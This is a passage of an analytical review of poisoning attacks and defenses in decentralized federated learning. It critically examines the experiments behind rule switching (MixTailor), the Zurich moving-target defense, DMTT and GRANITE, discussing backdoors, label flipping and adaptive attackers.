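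MixTailor always did better than the worst rule in its pool, but under each attack at least one rule in the pool beat it. Removing Bulyan from the pool raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while removing the geometric median lowered it. Switching therefore protects a designer who doesn't know which attack to expect from relying on the worst rule, but each weak rule in the pool reduces accuracy.

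MixTailor also remained robust when each honest participant held images of a single digit. In that test, the server first applied a method related to bucketing, so the result doesn't show that switching alone can handle such data. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues did not design MixTailor to stop backdoors.

Zhao and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 200 participants, of whom the server selected 40 per round. Between 2.5 and 10 percent of participants were malicious. The datasets were FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and CIFAR10 divided with α = 0.5. The pool contained Krum, Median, TrimmedMean and Bulyan. Zhao and colleagues measured damage as the loss of accuracy compared with FedAvg without an attack.

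When attackers sent noise, flipped labels or used "A little is enough", fixed rules and random switching gave similar protection, as expected, since none of these attacks targets a particular rule. When attackers used either of two attacks optimized against a chosen rule, a random draw from a hidden pool limited the damage better than any fixed rule they knew, and better than a draw from a known pool. The ranking stayed the same with 500 and 1,000 participants, and on CIFAR10 with α = 0.2 and α = 1.

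The known and hidden pools contained the same rules, so the hidden pool's advantage came from the attackers' poorer choice of attack and would disappear if they learned the rules. Zhao and colleagues point out that selecting participants for each round also helped, because it interrupted the attack. With 20 malicious participants among 200, an average of only four took part in each round, whereas a malicious neighbor in DFL can send a model every round.

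A weighted version did better still. The server trained on a small, clean dataset to get a trusted update, applied every rule in the pool, and favored the rules whose results were most similar to that update. A DFL node could compare the results with its own model instead, but with non-IID data, it would then favor the rule whose result is most like its own model, even if another rule preserves more of what its honest neighbors have learned.

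### Why the case is weaker without a server

A server can keep its aggregation rules secret because participants never run its software. In DFL, every node aggregates, so a malicious node can read the pool of rules from its own copy of the code. The realistic case is therefore that the attacker knows the pool, and only the random choice of rule provides protection. In the two-rule example, the damage in this case is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

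In centralized federated learning, the server draws one rule per round for everyone, so an attack that defeats one of three rules fails completely in two thirds of the rounds. In DFL, each honest node draws its own rule. With seven honest nodes, the chance that none draws the vulnerable rule in a given round is only 6 percent, so some poison enters the network in almost every round, and the affected nodes may pass it on.

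A bad draw can also do more harm in DFL. MixTailor combines gradients, which move the shared model by a small step, and its MNIST experiments ran for 50,000 iterations, so good and bad draws have time to balance out. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues study only settings where one iteration cannot change the accuracy much, and leave decentralized systems to future work. In the Zurich experiments, by contrast, the aggregated model replaces the node's entire model, and training lasts ten rounds. A node that draws the vulnerable rule with a probability of one third in each round has a 21 percent chance of drawing it at least five times. One node in three would also use it in the final round, with little or no training left to repair the damage.

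Switching can make honest models less alike. In a fully connected network, honest nodes that receive the same models and use the same rule start the next round from identical parameters. If seven nodes each pick one of three rules at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is about 1 in 700. They will usually start from two or three different models, and a node that picked Krum starts from a model trained on only one node's data. The reputation scores of honest models could then vary more, which would make false alarms more likely.

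The most basic limitation is that a random choice among rules that all fail gives no protection. This happens easily when a node has few neighbors or when attackers are in the majority. In the following examples, honest nodes report about 1.0 for a single parameter and attackers report 10. TrimmedMean removes one value from each end in the ring, two in the fully connected network and none in the star:

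| Values a node combines | FedAvg | Krum | Median | TrimmedMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, one malicious neighbor: 1.0, 1.1, 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ring, two malicious neighbors: 1.0, 10, 10 | 7.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outer node of a star, malicious center: 1.0, 10 | 5.5 | undefined | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Fully connected, seven attackers: three of 1.0, seven of 10 | 7.3 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |

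In the ring, Median and TrimmedMean are the same rule, because removing the highest and lowest of three values leaves the middle one. At an outer node of a star, both equal plain averaging. In the two cases with a malicious majority, every robust rule does worse than FedAvg. Feng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With label flipping at a PNR of 70 percent in the fully connected network, all four fixed rules had F1-scores below 0.2 on every dataset, so switching among them could add little.

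### Ye's test in DFL

Ye tested switching in DFL without also changing the topology. Ten fully connected nodes trained for ten rounds on IID data, and 10, 50 or 80 percent of them added noise to their models. Ye compared proactive and reactive switching with undefended FedAvg. On MNIST, switching made little difference. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, it helped when few nodes were malicious, but the benefit shrank as the share of malicious nodes grew. Proactive switching was generally better than reactive switching, and neither noticeably increased network traffic, processor load or memory use.

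These results cannot show that switching itself helped. A node that changes from FedAvg to a random robust rule gains the protection of that rule, and Ye did not test the same rules without switching. Noise is also a poor test of switching because the attacker doesn't tune it to any rule. Feng and colleagues make the same point about their own noise experiments.

On MNIST, the F1-score in proactive mode fell sharply even with one malicious node in ten. This is surprising because all three robust rules should tolerate one noisy model among nine honest ones trained on IID data. An implementation problem may be the cause.

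Reactive mode should have had an advantage because it also excludes suspects. Its late start may have made it less effective, since two rounds of plain averaging are enough for noise to spread. Its detector also used fixed thresholds, including a cosine similarity of 0.95. In Voyager's measurements, two honest models trained on IID MNIST data had a similarity of only 0.70, so Ye's detector may have flagged honest nodes too.

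The reactive version also has a security flaw that these experiments did not test. A node that detects attackers broadcasts their names, and the others exclude the named nodes without checking the accusation or who sent it. A node ignores the message only if its own name is on the list. An attacker could therefore name honest nodes and have the rest of the network discard their models.

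## How well does the defense work in experiments?

Feng and colleagues presented the 2024 framework at a conference that December. In their experiments, changing neighbors protected honest nodes from label flipping and noise even when 70% of nodes were malicious, but protected them much less against backdoors. Switching the aggregation rule helped mainly when few nodes were malicious. The paper presents its results under attack mostly as graphs, so many of the exact scores below come from Zeng's thesis.

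### One run per configuration

The main experiments used ten nodes, ten training rounds, α = 0.5 and PNRs of 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent. In each round, a node made three passes over its data on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and five on CIFAR10. Each network started as a ring, a star or a fully connected graph. The attackers flipped all their labels, added noise or planted a backdoor.

The researchers tested four versions of the defense. Three were reactive: one only changed neighbors, one only switched the rule, and one did both. The fourth was proactive and did both. They did not test a proactive version that only changed neighbors, so the results do not show the separate effect of each strategy in proactive mode.

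Zeng counts 1,020 experiments in four groups:

| Group | Combinations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 3 datasets × 3 values of α × 3 topologies × 4 rules | 108 |
| Attack, no defense | 3 datasets × 3 topologies × 4 rules × 3 attacks × 4 PNRs | 432 |
| Attack, MTD | 3 datasets × 3 topologies × 3 attacks × 4 PNRs × 4 versions | 432 |
| Attack, FedProx | 3 datasets × 2 attacks × 4 PNRs × with or without changing neighbors | 48 |

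FedProx is a training method that penalizes a node for moving its model far from the last aggregated one. Each group has as many runs as configurations, so each configuration ran only once.

Zeng also reused a single draw of attackers for each dataset and PNR, along with the same division of data. This makes the comparison between defenses fairer but does not show how much the scores depend on the draw. There are 120 ways to choose three attackers from ten nodes and 252 ways to choose five, and the results for each dataset use only one. In the star, the draw determined whether the center was malicious, which mattered more than the number of attackers.

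A single run can also be misleading because training under attack is erratic. With Krum as the fixed rule and half the nodes flipping labels, the F1-score on MNIST stayed at about 0.03 for five rounds, and Krum would have looked useless if training had stopped there. The score then jumped to 0.58 in the sixth round and 0.73 in the seventh.

The paper and the thesis also describe the attacks differently. In the paper, attackers add 50 percent noise and the backdoor's target is the fifth class, while in the thesis the noise ratio is 100 percent and the target is the digit 3. The two may not report exactly the same runs, although their scores mostly agree.

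### Label flipping and noise

With label flipping on MNIST in a fully connected network, the defense made little difference at low poisoned node ratios. At 10 percent, undefended FedAvg did about as well as the defended versions, and at 30 percent the reactive version that only changed neighbors was slightly ahead. At 50 percent, this version had an F1-score of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for FedAvg. At 70 percent, it had 0.92, compared with 0.24 for FedAvg, 0.25 for TrimmedMean, 0.17 for Median and 0.03 for Krum, which are all fixed rules.

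A score of 0.92 is plausible even though only three honest nodes remain at a PNR of 70 percent. At α = 0.5, a given digit makes up less than 1 percent of the data at about 23 percent of nodes. The chance that it is this rare at all three honest nodes is about 1 percent. If the three connect to each other, they will therefore usually have enough examples of every digit between them.

The results on the other two datasets were similar. At a PNR of 70 percent, Feng and colleagues report F1-scores above 0.8 on FashionMNIST and above 0.7 on CIFAR10 for the versions that change neighbors. For all four fixed rules, they report scores below 0.2 in the fully connected network, slightly lower than Zeng's figures for FedAvg and TrimmedMean on MNIST.

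The gap was even larger with noise. A single noisy node ruined FedAvg's performance. The three robust rules tolerated a PNR of 10 percent, but their scores dropped sharply at 30 percent and were close to 0.1 at 50 percent. Changing neighbors kept the F1-score at about 0.95 on MNIST, 0.82 on FashionMNIST and 0.70 on CIFAR10 for every PNR from 10 to 70 percent.

Label flipping is a more informative test than noise because the similarity score easily detects noise. When the group measured similarity on non-IID data, the score barely separated a label-flipping model from an honest one. The nodes must therefore have recognized most of these attackers by their loss, so the results support using both measures.

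### Switching the rule helped little at high PNRs

Ye tested switching only on IID data and left non-IID data to future work. Switching had the same limitation in Zeng's non-IID experiments. With label flipping on MNIST, the version that only switched the rule worked at PNRs of 10 and 30 percent, did much worse at 50 percent and collapsed at 70 percent. With noise, it beat undefended FedAvg at 10 percent, but Zeng attributes this to the pool containing only robust rules. At 50 percent, it was no better than FedAvg.

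Adding switching to neighbor changes made the defense against label flipping worse. The version that only changed neighbors had the highest score at every PNR. This makes sense because a plain average usually works better once a node has cut its links to the attackers.

The proactive and reactive modes performed about equally against noise when each used both strategies. Zeng concludes that the choice between them may depend on their resource use. The comparison gives no reason to change neighbors and rules every round if the node can wait for an alarm, at least against attacks this easy to detect.

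### Backdoors

Against backdoors, the combination of both strategies did best. These are Zeng's attack success rates on MNIST, where a lower figure is better:

| PNR | No defense | Reactive, neighbors only | Reactive, neighbors and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| 30% | 95% | 80% | 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% | 76% | 42% |

Changing neighbors alone halved the attack success rate (ASR) when one of the ten nodes was malicious, but it helped little against three attackers and hardly at all against five. Adding the switch to a robust rule lowered the ASR from 80 to 9 percent with three attackers, but with five the ASR was 75 percent. A robust rule can suppress a backdoor without identifying the attackers, but only if they are a small enough minority of the nodes.

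The reactive switch helped against backdoors even though the scores that trigger it are poor at detecting them. Some of this protection could come from false alarms, caused by honest nodes with different data. The defended nodes start with FedAvg, and the code that Zeng prints contains no step that returns a node to FedAvg after it has switched. A single false alarm would therefore leave the node with a robust rule for the following rounds.

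Both defended versions had a lower ASR at a PNR of 70 percent than at 50 percent, although one would expect the opposite. This may be because only three nodes were honest at 70 percent. If the backdoor worked every time at two of them and 28 percent of the time at the third, the average would be 76 percent, the figure for the version that only changes neighbors. One node that happened to lose its links to the attackers could therefore account for the whole improvement, but it would take repeated runs to tell.

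Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the defense does not fully stop backdoors. Across the three datasets, the versions that used both strategies had the lowest attack success rate in fully connected and star networks, but Feng and colleagues do not report this advantage in ring networks.

### Why the scores miss a backdoor

The loss test misses a backdoor because a node's held-out images do not contain the trigger. If honest models have losses between 0.40 and 0.50 and the backdoored model has a loss of 0.45, all the losses form one group and the node detects no attack.

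The attackers in Zeng's experiments stamped the X on images that really were 3s, so they did not need wrong labels, which raise the loss in label flipping.

The similarity test fails because the backdoor changes few parameters. If the strokes of the X are one pixel wide, it covers 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. In the digit network, 256 weights connect each pixel to the first layer of neurons, so the X involves 5,120 weights, about 2 percent of the network's parameters. The attacker can also reuse the connections that already lead to the answer 3. The corner of an MNIST image is almost always black. If black pixels have the value 0, training on honest images does not change the weights attached to them, including the planted ones.

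Feng and colleagues checked the scores in a fully connected network with one attacker. Unlike with noise, the scores of honest and backdoored models were too close together for the clustering step to separate them.

The attack was probably easier to detect than a carefully designed backdoor. Zeng set the share of poisoned samples to 100 percent, which suggests that every 3 in an attacker's training data had an X. The attacker's model may then have learned to rely on the X and become worse at recognizing ordinary 3s. A node with many 3s among its held-out images could detect this, which may be why changing neighbors had some effect at a PNR of 10 percent. An attacker could avoid the problem by leaving some of its 3s unmarked.

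### A CIFAR10 score that looks too good

When nodes changed neighbors reactively, the F1-score on CIFAR10 under attack was about 0.70. This is higher than the 0.584 that Feng and colleagues report for FedAvg in a fully connected network at α = 0.5 without an attack. But ten honest nodes that share everything should normally do better than fewer honest nodes that have to find each other among attackers.

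Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the defense's preference for neighbors with similar models. Running the defense in a network without attackers would test this explanation directly, but they did not do so.

The explanation also fits the MNIST results poorly. In the run whose links Zeng shows, the honest nodes formed one fully connected group instead of smaller groups of similar nodes, yet the defended score on MNIST was also above the published attack-free score, at 0.95 against 0.919. Grouping could still have occurred on CIFAR10, where honest models differ more, but grouping should lower the score if the test covers all ten classes equally.

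#### Which images did the nodes take the test on?

The choice of test images could explain the result. Feng and colleagues do not state whether they calculated the F1-score by testing each node's model on the standard CIFAR10 test set, which has 1,000 images from each class, or on local images with the same class proportions as that node's training data.

Testing on local images makes the task easier. At α = 0.5, a model that guesses classes in the proportions at its node would be right 25 percent of the time on local images, compared with 10 percent on a balanced test. A node also scores higher on local images if it keeps neighbors with similar data, whereas plain averaging produces a compromise between all nodes.

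Zeng's code measures the loss of received models on a dataset called a "local test dataset" in the thesis and a validation dataset in the paper. If the final F1-score was computed on the same images, the defense would have selected neighbors by their performance on the images used to score it. This would favor the defense in the comparison with FedAvg, which doesn't select neighbors.

The flat scores on CIFAR10 also suggest that each node was tested on images like its own. As the PNR rises from 10 to 70 percent, the number of honest nodes falls from nine to three, and their combined data fall from about 45,000 images to 15,000. If the nodes learned much from each other, losing two thirds of the honest data should have lowered the F1-score, but under noise it stayed at about 0.70. This makes more sense if each node relied mostly on its own data and was tested on similar images.

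#### Is the attack-free score too low?

Another possibility is that the attack-free score of 0.584 is not a suitable benchmark. Zeng reports higher attack-free scores for FedAvg in the fully connected network:

| Dataset | Attack-free, paper, α = 0.5 | Attack-free, thesis | Under attack, reactive, neighbors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.919 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.818 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
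| CIFAR10 | 0.584 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

On all three datasets, the defended scores are higher than the paper's attack-free scores, which is puzzling, but lower than the thesis's attack-free scores, as expected. Measured against the thesis's scores, the defense recovers most of the performance that the attack would have destroyed.

Zeng does not report α for these runs. The FedAvg scores are close to the paper's scores for nearly IID data, but Krum's score on CIFAR10 in the same comparison was 0.47, almost the same as the paper's 0.457 at α = 0.5 and far below its 0.693 at α = 100. If Zeng's runs used α = 0.5, two attempts at the same experiment gave FedAvg scores that differ by 0.18, which is more than the 0.12 by which the defense appears to improve on attack-free training.

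#### Twenty nodes

Feng and colleagues also tested a network of 20 nodes at a PNR of 30 percent. The F1-scores on CIFAR10 were 0.494 and 0.511, well below the 0.70 in the ten-node network. Some decline is normal because each node has about 2,500 images instead of 5,000. But the 14 honest nodes together have as much data as the seven honest nodes in the smaller network, and each has more peers to choose from. If connecting similar nodes explained the high score with ten nodes, the larger network should have offered better matches.

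The 20-node result is another reason to doubt that the defense improves training. It is close to what one would expect from the attack-free score of 0.584, so the score of 0.70 may be specific to the ten-node setup, its data split or its test images.

### How fair is the comparison?

The defense has its largest advantages at PNRs of 50 and 70 percent, where Krum, Median and TrimmedMean lack the honest majority they depend on. TrimmedMean, for example, is meant to discard as many values from each end as there are attackers (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding FL Defenses*). With five attackers among ten models, this would leave no values to average.

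The defense succeeds where these rules fail because it compares received models with the node's own model and data, so attackers cannot sway the comparison by outnumbering honest neighbors. But other defenses, including BALANCE and the Zurich group's own Sentinel, also judge received models locally. Sun and colleagues designed DFL-Dual specifically for cases where malicious neighbors outnumber honest ones and the data are highly non-IID, which they say earlier DFL defenses had not explicitly addressed. Comparing the defense with any of these would show what changing neighbors adds to judging models locally.

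A local-only baseline is even more important. A node that ignores all others is immune to poisoning, so its score is the same at every PNR. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest node training alone on MNIST had an F1-score of 0.90. At a PNR of 70 percent, the defense would then beat training alone by only 0.02, although it beats FedAvg by 0.68. If the local-only score were hypothetically 0.70, the difference would be 0.22, and the honest nodes would clearly have learned from each other. Neither the paper's list of baselines nor Zeng's includes local-only training, so the experiments show that the defense blocks poison but not that staying in the network is worthwhile.

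### Common weaknesses in evaluations

Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defenses for federated learning and identified six common weaknesses. The 2024 framework avoids three of them:

| Weakness | Share of the 50 papers | Does it apply to the 2024 framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on MNIST, which is too easy | about 30% | No, it also uses FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 |
| Similar data at all participants | about 50% | No, it uses α = 0.5 |
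| A training method that converges slowly | about 40% | No, nodes train for several passes per round |
| No test with a very large number of participants | 76% | Yes, it uses 10 or 20 nodes |
| Only simple attacks | about 40% | Yes, it uses label flipping, noise and a basic backdoor |
| No results for individual participants | 96% | Yes, it reports averages over honest nodes |

Khan and colleagues then repeated some experiments under different conditions to see how much these choices matter. With TrimmedMean and 20 percent of participants malicious, an attack designed to defeat the rule lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent on MNIST but by as much as 50 percent on CIFAR10. A defense can therefore look strong on MNIST because of the dataset. In the label-flipping results at a PNR of 10 percent, for example, undefended FedAvg did as well as the defense.

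Attacks do more harm when data are more uneven. On FashionMNIST, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced TrimmedMean's accuracy only from 88 to 86 percent without an attack, but from 80 to 59 percent under the same attack as before. A stronger attack reduced it to 51 percent at α = 0.1. Feng and colleagues also tested at α = 0.1, which is a better test of whether honest models still form one group. However, the scores that they and Zeng report for the different attacks and PNRs are for α = 0.5, where honest nodes still share many classes.

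The choice of attacks matters most when testing a defense that relies on detection. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and removes participants whose updates differ too much from the prediction. In one test on MNIST, it caught every malicious participant without removing an honest one. The researchers then designed an attack that keeps each malicious update close to the prediction. When participants trained with FedAvg on MNIST, FLDetector missed every malicious participant, whether they made up 5 or 20 percent of participants. Label flipping and noise attacks aren't designed to evade the Zurich framework's scores, so although a good defense must stop them, stopping them is far from enough to show that a defense is good.

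Small networks also hide the cost of scoring. Feng and colleagues argue that the extra computation is justified by the added security and that Krum has to compare models too. But Krum does not have to run them. Suppose that a node holds out 10 percent of its images, trains on the rest for three passes per round, and runs every other node's model on the held-out images. Training on an image takes about three times as much computation as running a model on it. With $n$ nodes, the cost of scoring relative to training is then

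$$\frac{0.1\,(n-1)}{0.9 \cdot 3 \cdot 3} = \frac{n-1}{81} .$$

Judging the models would take 11 percent as much computation as training them in a network of ten nodes, and 122 percent as much in a network of 100.

Average accuracy can be especially misleading with non-IID data. In Khan and colleagues' experiment on handwritten characters from 300 people, an attack lowered overall accuracy from 82 to 66 percent, but most participants' accuracy was below 66 percent. They also show that overall accuracy can hide damage to the less common classes. When one CIFAR10 class had ten times as many images as each of the others, overall accuracy under attack was 48 percent, while average accuracy per class was 27 percent.

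Common classes dominate the F1-score less if it gives each class equal weight. Zeng's score of 0.02 for models ruined by noise suggests that it does, because a model that always gives the same answer would score about that much. Averaging the score across nodes can still hide a poor result at one of them. At a PNR of 70 percent, an average of 0.92 could come from three honest nodes with scores of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.84. The lowest score would most likely belong to the node with the most unusual data, which a similarity-based defense is also most likely to cut off.

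## Does the defense hold against attackers who adapt to it?

The attackers in the 2024 experiments repeat the same attack in every round, whatever the honest nodes do. Feng and colleagues assume that attackers have only local knowledge. An attacker has its own data and models and may know the models its neighbors send, but it cannot see honest nodes' data or reputation scores. It may control several nodes. Feng and colleagues do not state whether attackers also know how the defense works, and they tested no attackers that use that knowledge.

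An adaptive attacker would shape its models to pass the node's tests, as Khan and colleagues did to defeat FLDetector. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zeng tested the 2024 framework against this kind of attacker, so its resistance to such attacks is unknown.

### What attackers could find out

The reputation scores are less secret than the threat model suggests. An attacker can calculate the similarity score because it has both its own model and the one its neighbor sent. Only the loss depends on data the attacker can't see, the neighbor's held-out images. The attacker can estimate the loss on its own data, but the estimate becomes less accurate as the two nodes' data differ more. Non-IID data therefore help the defender, but they also spread out the honest nodes' scores, so the attacker's estimate doesn't need to be as accurate.

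An honest node's links also show attackers how it judged their models. If the node keeps its link to an attacker, the attacker's last model probably passed, and if it cuts the link, the model failed. Attackers can also influence the thresholds a node uses to judge them, because the node derives those thresholds by clustering scores that include theirs. The random choice of aggregation rule adds some uncertainty, but every node has a copy of the pool of rules.

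Adapting also limits the damage an attacker can do, because a poisoned model passes the loss test only if it works almost as well on the node's data as honest models do. It can still cause errors that the held-out images do not reveal, such as mistakes on classes the node rarely sees or responses to a hidden trigger. Adaptive attackers would therefore probably concentrate on targeted errors and backdoors. The framework is already weak against these attacks, even when backdoors make no attempt to evade its scores.

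Attackers could also target the defense itself by getting honest nodes to drop each other, which would do harm even if no poisoned model entered an average.

### Why changing neighbors requires truthful reports

In a fixed network, a node needs a list of only its own neighbors, and an administrator can set up those links once. However, attackers can learn the topology and take over well-placed nodes. Changing neighbors avoids this problem, but a node then needs a list of the other nodes in the network.

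Feng and colleagues' topology algorithm assumes a complete list of nodes. In a large or open network, nodes must rely on each other's reports instead, and malicious nodes can hide honest ones, invent links, repeat outdated reports or flood the network with claims.

Even accurate model scores cannot help a node find an honest neighbor if it hears only about attackers. It either rejects every candidate and trains alone or, if its scores miss the poison, averages its model only with malicious ones. *AUPE* (2026), a paper on choosing random peers when some are malicious, cites an attack on Bitcoin in which malicious nodes controlled all of an honest node's connections.

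Signatures help only partly, since they stop a node from altering someone else's report but not from lying about its own links. Nesterenko and Tixeuil proved in 2009 how well connected a network must be for its nodes to map it correctly despite $k$ malicious ones. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network. Their limits depend on what the nodes have to achieve:

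- In weak discovery, the nodes either find the correct map or notice that someone is lying. This requires a connectivity of at least $k+1$.
- In strong discovery, every honest node finds the correct map despite the lies. Vaishnav and colleagues, who cite the result, give the requirement as more than $2k+1$ in one place and more than $2k$ in another.

A simple count supports the lower figure for strong discovery. In a network with connectivity $c$, any two nodes without a direct link have $c$ separate paths between them, and $k$ liars can corrupt at most $k$ of these. With $k+1$ paths, at least one is honest, so a lie leads to a contradiction. With $2k+1$ paths, the honest ones are in the majority. For ten nodes, this gives:

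| Topology | Connectivity | Most liars, weak discovery | Most liars, strong discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 9 | 8 | 4 |

If the stricter figure is right, the last entry falls to 3. The fully connected network does best, but it needs discovery least because every node already links directly to every other.

A network's connectivity can't exceed the number of neighbors of its least connected node, since removing those neighbors cuts that node off. With 30 malicious nodes among 100, strong discovery would require every node to have at least 61 neighbors, and few networks of phones or sensors come close to that.

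### How DMTT checks reports and models

Vaishnav and colleagues accept an incomplete map of the network in DMTT (Dynamic MURMURA with Trusted Topology), which they presented in August 2026. They want each node's map to be exact for its direct neighbors, fairly reliable for nodes two links away, and only probabilistic for the rest. DMTT separately determines which nodes a node can reach, whose reports about the network it should trust, and whose models it should use.

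A node judges whether a neighbor is reachable by keeping a running average of how often that neighbor acknowledges its messages. This average measures the quality of the link, not whether the neighbor is honest.

When a link appears or disappears, a node that observes the change sends out a signed claim with a version number, so that others can reject forged and outdated claims. If possible, the nodes at both ends of the link sign. A node that receives claims about a link treats their senders as witnesses and gives witness $j$ the weight

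$$\psi_j = T_j\, e^{-\xi h_j} ,$$

where $T_j$ is its trust in the witness, $h_j$ is the number of links the claim has traveled, and $\xi$ sets how quickly distance reduces the weight. If $S^+$ is the total weight of the witnesses who support the link and $S^-$ that of those who deny it, the node's confidence in the link is essentially $S^+/(S^+ + S^-)$. It accepts the link if this confidence is high enough and the support comes from enough different neighbors. A stricter mode also requires $k+1$ paths with no intermediate nodes in common.

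For example, suppose three witnesses with a trust of 0.9 support a link and one with a trust of 0.3 denies it, all from the same distance. The confidence in the link is 2.7/3.0, or 0.9. If ten colluding nodes with a trust of 0.5 deny it instead, the confidence falls to 2.7/7.7, or 0.35. The method therefore depends on lowering the colluding nodes' trust before they can outvote honest witnesses.

Trust comes from each witness's record. If $a_j$ is the evidence that node $j$ reports truthfully and $b_j$ the evidence that it does not, its reputation is

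$$R_j = \frac{a_j}{a_j + b_j} .$$

Evidence counts for less as it ages. Trust equals reputation unless there is so little evidence that the reputation is very uncertain, in which case a penalty lowers trust.

In the experiments, the most important evidence comes from node $i$ checking that each node $j$ it exchanged a message with in this round lists $i$ as a neighbor. Node $i$ can do this without knowing anything else about the network. If trust starts with one unit of evidence on each side, two contradictions in a row lower it to 0.23, below the 0.25 that DMTT requires.

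A node then judges the models. It runs each one on its own held-out data and calculates a compatibility score that rises with accuracy and falls with the uncertainty due to limited training data, the measure that DMTT takes over from MURMURA. A model must pass three checks:

- Its compatibility score is at least 60 percent of the score of the node's own model.
- The node's trust in its sender is at least 0.25.
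- Its parameter vector is at most five times as long as the node's own.

The node selects up to five of the senders that pass, based on a weighted sum of compatibility, trust and link quality, minus a penalty for communication. It gives its own model half the weight in the average.

### DMTT's results with 100 mobile nodes

Vaishnav and colleagues simulated 100 devices that move at random and can exchange models when they are close enough. The devices learned to recognize physical activities from motion sensor data, with six activities in the UCI HAR dataset and twelve in PAMAP2. Both datasets were split among the devices using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. Between 10 and 80 percent of the devices were malicious. Training lasted 50 rounds, and the reported accuracies are averages over the last ten rounds and three runs.

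Every malicious node carried out the same combined attack, adding strong Gaussian noise to its model ($\sigma = 10$) and claiming to have only malicious neighbors. The experiments included no label flipping, backdoors or attacks optimized to stay close to honest models.

DMTT's accuracy was at least 0.862 on UCI HAR and above 0.829 on PAMAP2 at every share of malicious nodes, while plain averaging never exceeded 0.22 on UCI HAR. The comparison with local-only training, which few other studies include, is less favorable. These are results on UCI HAR:

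| Malicious nodes | DMTT | Local-only | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.960 | 0.920–0.923 | 0.768–0.887 |
| 30% | 0.936 | 0.920–0.923 | 0.768–0.887 |
| 40–60% | 0.880–0.907 | 0.919–0.922 | 0.734–0.819 |
| 80% | 0.908 | 0.927 | 0.927 |

(The ranges in the first two rows cover shares from 10 to 30 percent.)

In Vaishnav and colleagues' results for UCI HAR, an honest node would have done better with local-only training than with DMTT when 40 percent or more of the nodes were malicious. This contradicts their statement that DMTT is the only method that beats local-only training on both datasets at every share of malicious nodes. On PAMAP2, they report that DMTT beat local-only training at every share, with local-only accuracy ranging from 0.823 to 0.873.

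Poisoning cannot explain the shortfall on UCI HAR, because malicious models had no weight in any honest node's average. Vaishnav and colleagues suggest that nodes had too few honest neighbors within range. But a device's range covered half the area, so even when 80 percent of nodes were malicious, an honest node had on average nine or ten honest neighbors within range and needed at most five. Another possible cause is that averaging with honest nodes that held different data did more harm than good.

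Krum, BALANCE and UBAR also did not consistently beat local-only training. UBAR, which filters neighbors first by distance and then by loss, reached 0.894 on PAMAP2 with 10 percent malicious nodes but averaged 0.395 at 50 percent, with very large differences between runs. BALANCE never exceeded 0.170 on PAMAP2, and on UCI HAR it fell from 0.537 at 40 percent to 0.078 at 70 percent.

The figures for BALANCE are hard to believe. As Fang and colleagues define it, BALANCE rejects any model whose distance from the node's own model is more than 30 percent of the length of the node's own model. The noise in this attack is hundreds of times as long as an honest model, so BALANCE should have rejected every noisy model. A node that rejected all its neighbors' models would have trained alone and scored about 0.92. The version of BALANCE in this comparison may have had unsuitable settings or an error.

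### Did trust in reports make the difference?

The length check should have been enough to stop the attack on its own, so the results do not show that checking reports about the network added any protection. The UCI HAR network has about 178,000 parameters, so noise with $\sigma = 10$ has a length of about 4,200. With PyTorch's default starting values, the model has a length of about 11, and the check rejects anything more than five times as long as the node's own model. Vaishnav and colleagues also found that changing the required trust from 0.25 to 0.10 or 0.50 hardly affected accuracy. They did not test DMTT without the trust scores.

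The malicious nodes were also as easy to detect as possible because they left every honest neighbor off their lists. They failed the check in every round, and with 30 percent of nodes malicious, trust in them fell to 0.012, compared with 0.986 for honest nodes. A malicious node that reports its links truthfully would keep its trust, so only the checks on its model could detect it.

Vaishnav and colleagues argue that a node that alternates between true and false reports gains little influence because its reputation remains uncertain, but this does not follow from their settings. With one report per round, such a node would have a trust of about 0.5, twice the required level, and an uncertainty of about 0.15, half the level at which the penalty begins.

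Other parts of the design remain untested too. The published settings cover only direct confirmation and contradiction, so the experiments may not have used witnesses. Each simulated node could calculate every device's position from a shared random seed, so it had the true map without having to discover it. The researchers also ran the system as separate processes with real message exchange, but only with ten nodes. Accuracy in that test was within 0.07 of the simulation's, which is a wide margin because DMTT and local-only training differ by less than that in the table.

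Each client on UCI HAR had only about 15 held-out examples, and the researchers describe a single held-out set per client. Nodes therefore seem to have chosen their peers using the same examples that determined their final accuracy. This would favor DMTT over local-only training, so DMTT's lower scores from 40 percent upward are stronger evidence against it.

The theory behind DMTT includes a bound for imperfect screening. Its error term grows with the square of the weight that malicious models retain. It also grows as the learning rate shrinks, so lowering the learning rate does not compensate for imperfect screening. This is because poison shifts the parameters directly, while honest learning moves them by an amount proportional to the learning rate.

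### Attackers who flood the list of candidates

GRANITE, by Belal and colleagues, protects random neighbor selection by having each node record every identifier it encounters. The node fills each place in its neighbor list with the recorded identifier that ranks first under that place's own ranking function. Repeating an identifier does not improve its rank, so flooding helps attackers only until the node has heard of all of them.

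Once a node knows all $B$ attackers, their share of its candidates can only fall as it discovers more honest nodes. If it knows $C$ honest nodes, the share is $B/(B+C)$. With 30 attackers among 100 nodes, the share is 75 percent when the node knows ten honest nodes, 50 percent when it knows 30, and 30 percent when it knows all 70. Belal and colleagues show that the share falls exponentially after an initial warm-up period.

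Even if each neighbor has a 30 percent chance of being malicious, a node with ten random neighbors has a malicious majority in about 5 percent of rounds. GRANITE therefore sets its aggregation rule to tolerate the largest number of malicious neighbors that a node is likely to have. Under the rules it uses, a node compares the models it receives with its own and either discards the most distant ones or limits their influence.

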